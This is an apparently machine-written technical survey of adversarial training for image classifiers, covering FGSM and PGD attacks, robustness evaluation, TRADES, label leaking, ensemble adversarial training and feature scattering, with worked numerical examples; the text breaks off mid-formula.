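# Adversarial training with mixed examples, feature scattering and margin losses: protection against unseen attacks and the cost of retraining

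## Adversarial training and the meanings of "unseen attack"

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm repeatedly alters the inputs so that the current model fails on them, and the model then learns from the altered inputs and their correct labels. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one made with high confidence. They have since applied it to speech systems and language models. Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because the algorithm has to compute each altered input. It also may not protect the model if a real attacker uses a different kind of attack from the one used in training.

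It is hard to say in general whether the protection carries over to an "unseen" attack, partly because papers use the word to mean different things. An attack can be unseen because it runs for longer or changes the input by more than the attacks used in training, or because someone designed it to defeat the defence.

### Scores, losses and a small worked case

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed number of classes. For each class i, it computes a score z_i, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Training also needs a measure of how bad an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. This loss is close to zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

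An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such inputs for neural networks in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that they arise because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. In a linear model with many inputs, many tiny changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the output.

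Suppose a linear classifier labels images of 1,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, as "cat" or "dog". The lead of "cat" over "dog" is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. If the lead is 2 for a photograph of a cat, the probability of "cat" is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Shifting every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the lead reduces it by 0.003 per pixel, or 3 in total. The lead becomes −1, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.73, and the loss rises to 1.31. In an image of ten pixels, the same shift would lower the lead by only 0.03, which is too little to change the label unless the lead was already close to zero.

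The direction of the thousand shifts matters as much as their size. If their signs were random, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the lead would typically move by about 0.1.

### Budgets and norms

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may replace the whole picture, so any claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the threat model allows, and it is meaningful only with a norm, the rule for measuring the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

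The perturbations a = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and b = (0.5, 0, 0, 0) of a four-pixel image have sizes 0.3 and 0.5 in ℓ∞, and 0.6 and 0.5 in ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 therefore allows a but not b, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.55 allows b but not a.

The gap widens with the number of pixels. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, and a common ℓ∞ budget for it is 8 steps on the 0–255 colour scale, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by that amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 size of only 1, but its ℓ∞ size is about 32 times the budget.

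Neither norm measures what people see. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that threat models based on such norms are "highly limited" and match real threats poorly. They still consider these threat models useful, because a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

### Two attacks and a training objective

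The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, does to a network what the worked case did to a linear model:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct class, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. For a linear two-class model, this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They also added random noise while training a neural network, but this hardly helped, and the network still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples.

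A deep network is only roughly linear, so the best direction changes along the way and one big step can miss. FGSM's inventors wanted speed, not the best possible attack, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pointed out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

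The projection Π returns the point to the allowed region whenever a step has left it. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD10 is PGD with ten steps. The search often starts from a random point inside the region.

Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Its standard objective is a minimax problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work:

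min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that most raises the current model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed input. In practice, the program runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, then updates the weights on the results. The attack has to start again for the next batch because the model has changed. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) reports that Huang and colleagues had already written down a minimax problem of this kind in 2015.

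The objective is appealing because it covers every perturbation in S, whatever algorithm produced it. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed attack can fool the model on that input. But PGD only approximates the maximum. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient attacks on those networks, but as they acknowledge, it cannot exclude a rare point with a much higher loss.

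### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and has two main ways to attack without it.

One kind of unseen attack is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then uses them on the target. This works because different models often fail on the same altered inputs, but how well it works depends on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 50.0% under a seven-step white-box PGD attack. When the same attack was run on an independently trained copy and the resulting examples were used on the original network, its accuracy was 64.2%. With examples from a copy trained only on clean images, accuracy was 86.0%, just 1.3 percentage points below the clean-image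 figure.

The other way is to query the target model and use its outputs. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by changing the input slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. Even if it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between two classes. These attacks are slow, and Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for them to take more than 100,000 queries.

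A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. A model that is robust to the best white-box attack is therefore also robust to black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. One successful perturbation proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a failed attack does not prove that the input is safe, so the result depends on which attack was used. A better attack can lower the figure but not raise it, which makes the measured value an upper bound on the share of inputs that are safe within the allowed perturbation budget.

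For the same CIFAR-10 network, the bound fell from 50.0% robust accuracy against seven steps of PGD to 45.8% against twenty. Different attacks also succeed on different inputs. If one attack succeeds on inputs 1 to 30 of a hundred and another on inputs 21 to 50, robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone but 50% against the two together. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to count an input as lost if any attack succeeds on it.

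The bound can be very loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested over 50 published models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

One common reason is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide for an attack, so the model looks more robust than it is. The scale of the logits alone can cause this. If all logits in the cat-and-dog example are multiplied by 100, the classifier gives the same answer to every image, but the lead of 2 becomes 200, and the probability of "dog" falls to around 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes zero too, so PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10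 defence in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to measure its robustness far more accurately.

Masking was no rarity. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also listed warning signs:

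- one-step attacks beat iterative ones
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones
- random search succeeds where gradients fail
- unlimited perturbations do not bring accuracy to zero
- a larger budget brings no more successes

These signs can reveal gradient masking, but their absence does not rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) presented a counterexample to the assumption that a defence showing none of the five signs is free of masking.

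### Six senses of "unseen"

An attack can be new to a model in at least six ways, listed here roughly from least to most demanding for the defence.

1. **More steps of the same attack.** For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, going from seven steps to twenty cost about four points. Training on a one-step attack can fare far worse. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network in this way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale it classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 1.5% under the iterated version. An ordinary network managed 0.7%.

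2. **Another algorithm or loss within the same budget.** The CW attack, in this literature, is PGD run on a margin loss (one built on the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong score) instead of cross-entropy. It left the CIFAR-10 network at 46.8%, close to the PGD figure. Query-based searches belong here too. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing only with the training attack probably overstates robustness, however strong that attack once was, because the training has tuned the model against it.

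3. **A larger budget.** On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 held up at every smaller ε and lost accuracy sharply just above it. Kurakin and colleagues had a harder time with one-step training: a fixed ε gave robustness at that value only, so they drew a random ε for each image. There is a ceiling on what one can reasonably ask. An attacker who may move each pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

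4. **Another norm.** For CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, an ℓ2 budget anywhere between 0.031 and 1.74 permits some changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, and forbids some that it permits. Training on one set leaves part of the other uncovered. The early evidence was mixed. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other metrics, while the MNIST network above kept good accuracy against fairly large ℓ2 perturbations. PGD produced that second result, so it too is an upper bound.

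5. **Another kind of change.** Rotating a photograph by a few degrees barely troubles a person but can change many pixels by a lot, which puts it outside any small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. Blur, fog and snow do the same in their own ways, as do the echo and noise that a room adds when a loudspeaker plays a recording to a microphone. Carlini and colleagues recommend rotations and common image corruptions as tests for defences that claim general robustness, provided nobody has trained on them. Adversarial training normally claims less, namely robustness under one stated threat model, so a failure here does not refute it. It does show how little the claim may be worth in use.

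6. **An attack designed against the defence.** An adaptive attacker studies how the defence works, asks why existing attacks fail on it, and builds one that should not. No finite list of tests settles this case. Such an attack may also stay inside the original budget, which is why the order is only rough: a model could pass every rotation test and still fall to an adaptive attack within its own ε.

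Researchers have not settled on one of these meanings. Kang and colleagues, who introduced the term "unforeseen attack" in 2019, meant changes such as fog, snow and JPEG artefacts. Others have used it for any attack absent from training, even one no stronger than those the model had trained on. To end the confusion, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) proposed a formal definition in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, under which an adversary is unforeseen when its set of allowed perturbations strictly contains the set used in training. An attack with a larger perturbation budget is the clearest example, while a longer PGD run or a new loss within the training ε does not qualify.

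So two papers can disagree about whether the same network is robust to unseen attacks even if both measure correctly, because they can mean different things by "unseen". When Mądry and colleagues wrote that a network robust to PGD would resist "a wide range of attacks", their argument concerned attacks within S, the set of perturbations allowed in training, and mostly attacks that use gradients. It gives a reason to expect protection against attacks with more steps or other losses, but not against attacks with larger budgets, other norms or rotated images. Claims of protection against those need separate evidence.

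## Mixing clean and perturbed examples in training

The minimax objective has no separate term for unaltered images. But most images a deployed classifier receives are unaltered, and a model that withstands attacks but misclassifies them is of little use. Many methods therefore keep clean examples in the training loss in some form. The proportions of the mix mainly affect the balance between clean and robust accuracy. For protection against unseen attacks, how the perturbed examples were made matters at least as much as the proportions.

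### Four training losses

The oldest form of mixed training is a weighted sum. Goodfellow and his co-authors computed the loss twice for each image, once on the original x and once on its FGSM version x′, and minimised

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x′, y)

The weight α ranges from 0, where training uses only perturbed images, to 1, where it is ordinary training on clean images. Hybrid adversarial training, a 2020 method for speaker recognition, gives the clean and perturbed losses equal weight.

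For ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues split the minibatch, the small group of images behind a single update of the weights. Out of m images they replaced k with perturbed versions and left the rest alone:

Loss = [ Σ L(clean images) + λ · Σ L(perturbed images) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Here λ is the weight of a perturbed image relative to a clean one. Each image appears in a batch either clean or perturbed, but not both, so the batch doesn't grow. They used batches of m = 32 images, k = 16 of them perturbed, with λ = 0.3, so perturbed images made up half the batch but carried only 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the weight. They also trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates. That delay made no significant difference, but longer ones reduced accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%.

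Mądry and colleagues trained on perturbed examples only. Their loss is L(θ, x′, y), with x′ from PGD, which is the weighted sum at α = 0 or the split batch at k = m. This still limits the clean loss, because the unaltered image is itself one of the allowed perturbations (δ = 0), so if the worst loss in the region is small, the clean loss is small too. The method has some mathematical support from Danskin's theorem, which implies that for a smooth loss the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but in the group's experiments the loss on perturbed images fell steadily.

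The fourth loss keeps the clean term and replaces the perturbed one with a penalty for changed predictions. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, called this method TRADES. They started from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. TRADES has one term for each:

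L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

In this formula, f(x) stands for the predicted probabilities, and β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ) sets how heavily the loss penalizes changes in the prediction. Implementations commonly measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes.

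The penalty does not use the correct label y. If the model classifies a cat as a dog throughout the allowed region, the penalty is close to zero, and only the first term corrects the mistake. The attack inside the training loop doesn't need y either, because it runs PGD on the penalty itself. It must start from a copy of the image with a little random noise added, because at x′ = x the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Since the penalty needs no labels, it can also be applied to unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes a version that uses such images, with an ordinarily trained model supplying the missing labels for the first term.

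### One batch under two weightings

In the cat-and-dog example of the previous section, the loss was 0.13 on the clean photograph and 1.31 on the perturbed one. Suppose a batch holds 16 clean images, each with a loss of 0.13, and 16 perturbed images, each with a loss of 1.31.

- With λ = 1, the batch loss is (16 × 0.13 + 16 × 1.31) / 32 = 0.72.
- With λ = 0.3, it is (16 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 16 × 1.31) / 20.8 = 0.40.

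The perturbed images account for 91% of the total loss in the first case and 75% in the second. So even with a nominal weight of 23%, they contribute most of the loss while the attack works well. As the model becomes more robust, the losses on clean and perturbed images move closer together, and the perturbed images' share falls towards 23%.

For the same photograph, TRADES instead adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. The attack lowers the predicted probability of "cat" from 88% to 27%, a KL divergence of 0.83. With β = 1 the loss is 0.13 + 0.83 = 0.96, and with β = 6 it is about 5.1, nearly all of it from the penalty.

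### What the mix does to clean and robust accuracy

Kurakin and colleagues varied k, the number of perturbed images in a batch of 32, and tested each network on clean images and on the kind of one-step attack it had trained against. Part of their results, with perturbations of 2 and 16 on the 0–255 scale:

| Perturbed images in the batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 16 |
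|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Four perturbed images per batch give most of the gain without reducing clean accuracy. Going from half the batch to all of it loses another 1.3 points on clean images and gains almost nothing against the attack, which is why they settled on 16. But the last two columns cover only the attack used in training. As the previous section noted, iterated attacks defeated a network trained this way, so the table doesn't show which mix works best against stronger attacks.

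Training with PGD causes a larger drop in clean accuracy. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Some small networks that could learn the task from clean images predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD.

TRADES uses a parameter, β, to control the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network at ten values of β and attacked each trained network with 20 steps of PGD. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lifted robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 added 6.0 points of robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points, a much larger loss for each point gained. On MNIST, the same range of β reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

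They also compared several training losses on larger CIFAR-10 networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and 20 steps of PGD:

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and perturbed, after Kurakin and colleagues | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Perturbed only, Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because when Zhang and colleagues trained a network with Mądry's method themselves, its clean accuracy was 85.49%, about two points below the figure in the table. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether adding clean images to the loss helps at all. TRADES's gain of about ten points at β = 6 is too large to dismiss this way, and it held up when Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps (56.43%). However, they were testing their own method, and PGD is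 similar to the attack used in training.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a case where the trade-off is unavoidable. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, both on clean inputs and under attack.

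In the example, though, accuracy and robustness conflict because the attacker is allowed to move an input into a region where the true label is different. Perturbations within ε = 8/255 rarely change what a person sees in a photograph. If people can be both accurate and robust to perturbations of this size, the loss of accuracy in practice more likely comes from the models, the amount of data or the training method.

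Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 points in a deeper network and 0.8 points in the standard one. They also noted that adversarial training had raised clean accuracy in earlier work on small datasets. They suggested that perturbed examples reduce overfitting, which helps when labelled data are scarce but hurts when a model already fits its training set poorly, as on ImageNet.

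### Separate batch-normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation may contribute to the drawbacks of mixing clean and perturbed images. This layer rescales each internal feature of a network by its mean and variance over the current minibatch. If a minibatch contains both kinds of image, the layer computes a single mean and variance for each feature across all of them.

Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2. After normalisation, the clean images centre on −0.71 and the perturbed ones on +0.71. If the two groups were in separate batches, both would centre on zero.

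Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that removing the clean images from training greatly improved robustness, which is at odds with Kurakin's table. They blamed the pooling of normalisation statistics across clean and perturbed images. They proposed keeping the mix but either giving the network separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image or using a form of normalisation that doesn't depend on the batch. If they are right, the clean images themselves did little harm.

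*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie et al., 2019) uses the same technique to improve recognition of ordinary images rather than security. Its method, AdvProp, sends perturbed images through an auxiliary set of normalisation layers. The aim of better recognition makes sense only if the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images is not inevitable.

The two-layer design is difficult to use for defence because someone has to choose which set of layers to use at test time without knowing whether an incoming image is clean or perturbed, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out. A robust accuracy measured with the "perturbed" layers and a clean accuracy measured with the "clean" layers belong, in effect, to two different models. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*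 (2024) proposes separating the statistics only during training. Afterwards, the network classifies every input with the layers that had processed perturbed images.

These experiments all date from 2016 to 2024, most from before 2021, so their percentages do not indicate what the best current methods achieve.

### Label leaking

The results so far concern how much of the batch to perturb. Kurakin and colleagues also found that the choice of attack can make the measured robustness meaningless. They trained one ImageNet network on FGSM examples and another on examples from a similar one-step attack, which moves the image towards the class that the model considers least likely. They then tested each network with its own training attack:

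| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An attack should make images harder to classify. The first network did up to 12 points *better* on attacked images than on clean ones.

This probably happens because FGSM computes its gradient for the correct label, so the pattern it adds depends on that label. A single step makes this pattern simple and regular, and a network can learn to infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking.

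The high score does not carry over to other attacks. By their definition, a label has leaked if the model classifies an adversarial image correctly when the attack used the true label to make it, but incorrectly when the attack did not. An attacker can therefore get past this part of the apparent robustness by leaving the true label out of the calculation, without a larger perturbation budget, extra steps or a new norm. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. Mądry and colleagues saw the same overfitting in their FGSM-trained networks, which at large budgets showed no robustness to PGD and did poorly even on clean images.

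Earlier work had missed label leaking because the effect was small there. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier trained by Goodfellow and his co-authors, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, and ordinary adversarial errors had hidden them. They advised against testing robustness with FGSM in its original form. One can instead replace the true label with the model's predicted label, or maximise the difference between the predictions for the clean and perturbed inputs, as the inner loop of TRADES essentially does.

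### Perturbed examples from other models

One-step training can still fail when the attack doesn't use the true label. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the loss on one-step examples can fall equally well in two ways. The model can become robust, or its loss surface can become so sharply curved near each image that a single gradient step no longer finds a harmful perturbation.

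They found the second in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues, which had trained on the least-likely-class attack and so had no label leak. That attack reached 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack could find against an ordinary network of the same design, but only 7% against the adversarially trained one. The trained network's accuracy was 73.4% under the one-step white-box attack. It fell to 63.7% when the examples came from another, undefended network, and a transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is a warning sign of gradient masking. Accuracy fell to 35.2% when the white-box attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient.

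Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its perturbed examples from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed, so the model in training can't weaken those examples. Tramèr and colleagues replaced half of each minibatch with perturbed images. For each batch, they randomly chose either the current model or one of two or three fixed models to generate the perturbations.

The aim was to resist black-box attacks. Training against strong iterative attacks had not yet succeeded on ImageNet, so white-box robustness seemed out of reach at that scale, but black-box robustness seemed more achievable. A model trained on examples transferred from some networks may resist examples transferred from others. Tramèr and colleagues supported this idea with a theorem adapted from work on models that train on some data sources and face a new one. The theorem bounds the error under a future black-box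 attack, provided that attack is not much stronger on average than the ones used in training.

To test it, they made adversarial examples on networks not used in training. The accuracies below are for Inception ResNet v2, a large image classifier, at ε = 16/256. The last column is the lowest accuracy under any transfer attack they tried.

| Training | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
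|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| One-step adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

The ensemble method gained 7.5 points over one-step training against the attacks it was designed for, and lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy. Stronger white-box attacks, both iterative attacks and one-step attacks with a random start, did about as much damage as before.

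More variety in the training examples helped little. For Inception v3, a smaller network, adding a third fixed model raised accuracy under the worst transfer attack only from 66.0% to 66.6%. Accuracy under the one-step white-box attack fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, because the network was trained on fewer examples made against itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the model being trained, and only marginally from variety.

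Ensemble training had mixed results against outsiders' attacks. In a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, the large ensemble-trained network finished first of 70 entries in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on images chosen to be easy. Most of the top entries in the final round built on it. However, a high average can hide low accuracy against particular attacks. The overall winner of the final, a denoising method from another team, fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a team that added random changes to each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network.

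Transfer attacks then improved. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced one that uses skip connections, which in many image networks carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the layer's output. The attack gives more weight to the gradient that flows through these connections, and its examples fool other networks much more often.

In a note added to their paper in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that this attack cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%, compared with 73% in their own worst transfer test at nearly the same perturbation limit. The theorem still holds, but its bound doesn't cover attacks much stronger than those used in training, as this one was. They added that their method still improved robustness to the newer attacks, but that adversarial training with multi-step attacks, by then feasible on ImageNet, had superseded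 it in both white-box and black-box settings.

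## Feature scattering, margin losses and their combination

Ensemble training changes which network makes the perturbed examples. Another line of work keeps the current network and changes the loss that the attack raises. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, but the training loop works with any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the input. Different losses produce different perturbations, and therefore different training examples. Feature scattering and the margin loss are two such choices, and hybrid adversarial training (HAT) adds both to cross-entropy.

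### Reasons for perturbing a batch together

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, gave several reasons for replacing cross-entropy in the attack, including label leaking, where a network learns to infer the correct class from the perturbation. They considered the known remedies inadequate because adding attack steps lengthens training in proportion, and aiming the attack at a wrong class doesn't remove the leak entirely. Feature scattering generates the attack without using labels.

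Zhang and Wang also objected that ordinary attacks perturb each image separately. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the training data fix the decision boundary only in that part, so elsewhere it can lie almost anywhere. An attack that uses labels pushes every image towards the nearest part of the boundary. Many perturbed images therefore end up crowded into the same regions, and the training set loses its original structure. Zhang and Wang wanted perturbations that account for how the images in a batch relate to one another. They expected these to be more varied, which matters because robust training needs more data than ordinary training.

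The argument from label leaking is weaker than it looks, because the attack inside TRADES doesn't use labels either. A trained network's output also contains its predicted label, so an attack that drives the output away from its clean value mostly drives it away from the correct class. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, asked how feature scattering would compare with PGD training on predicted labels.

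Another reviewer pointed out that feature scattering combines two ideas, an attack without labels and an attack on the whole batch, and that the first can be used without the second. The batch attack was the newer idea. The reviewer knew of no earlier method in which the perturbation of one image depends on the others.

### The distance between two sets of features

Take a batch of n clean images and their n perturbed versions. The "features" are the network's outputs just before the softmax, in other words the logits. Let fᵢ be the logits of clean image i and f′ⱼ those of perturbed image j. The cost of matching the two is their cosine distance:

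Cᵢⱼ = 1 − (fᵢ · f′ⱼ) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖f′ⱼ‖)

The cost of a pair is 0 if the two lists of logits point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The costs of all pairs form an n × n matrix.

Cosine distance ignores vector length, so multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged, and the numerical trick that made the cross-entropy gradient vanish in the cat-and-dog example has no effect here. But adding the same constant to every logit can change the distance, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. The logits (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at distance 1, while adding 10 to each gives (12, 10) and (10, 12), which are at distance 0.016. A third NeurIPS reviewer asked Zhang and Wang to justify measuring cosine distance on logits.

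To get from a matrix of costs to one distance, they used optimal transport. Imagine that each clean image holds a pile of sand of weight 1/n and each perturbed image is a hole of the same size. A transport plan T lists how much sand Tᵢⱼ goes from pile i to hole j. The optimal-transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

D = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Every entry of T is at least zero, and every row and every column adds up to 1/n. The general definition allows unequal weights, but equal weights are the natural choice for a batch. With equal weights, at least one optimal plan pairs each clean image with exactly one perturbed image, though not necessarily with its own perturbed version.

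Feature scattering looks for the perturbations, each within ε of its own image, that make D as large as possible.

Suppose a batch of two has these costs:

| | Perturbed image 1 | Perturbed image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Clean image 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Matching each image with itself has a transport cost of ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.65, and matching each with the other has a cost of ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.35. A plan that sends an amount t, between 0 and ½, along each self-match has a cost of 0.35 + 0.6t. This is lowest at t = 0, where each image is matched with the other, so D = 0.35.

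Both images have moved far individually, but as a set they have moved much less, because each now has features close to the other's original features. Swapping features therefore does little to increase the attack's objective.

If a perturbation exchanged the features of a cat image and a dog image, the classifier would get both wrong, which is what an attacker wants. The cross-entropy loss would be high, but the transport distance would be low. Feature scattering instead favors perturbed images whose features are unlike those of any clean image in the batch. This fits the aim of variety but makes the method a less direct search for errors.

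The batch size should matter too. With a single image, only one plan exists, and D is the distance between the image's clean and perturbed features. In a large batch, each perturbed image has many clean images whose features might be close to its own. A reviewer asked for results at several batch sizes for this reason. Zhang and Wang did compare optimal transport with two simpler rules: matching each image only with itself (0.65 in the example) and matching it equally with all perturbed images (0.50). The first rule keeps the attack free of labels but drops the coupling between images, so comparing it with optimal transport separates the effect of the coupling from the effect of not using labels.

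Optimal transport can also limit the attacker. Bertolace models an attacker who shifts the whole data distribution under a single transport budget, so moving one image further leaves less of the budget for the others. In feature scattering, each image has its own limit ε, and optimal transport only measures the resulting shift.

### Sinkhorn's approximation

Exact solvers can find the optimal transport plan by linear programming, but they are slow. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, noted that the time grows at least as fast as d³ log d for two distributions over d points. For a few hundred points, computing one distance could take more than a few seconds, and adversarial training needs a new distance at every attack step of every batch.

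Cuturi's remedy was to reward plans for spreading the sand out. The reward is the entropy H(T) = −Σ Tᵢⱼ log Tᵢⱼ, and the problem becomes

minimise Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − η · H(T)

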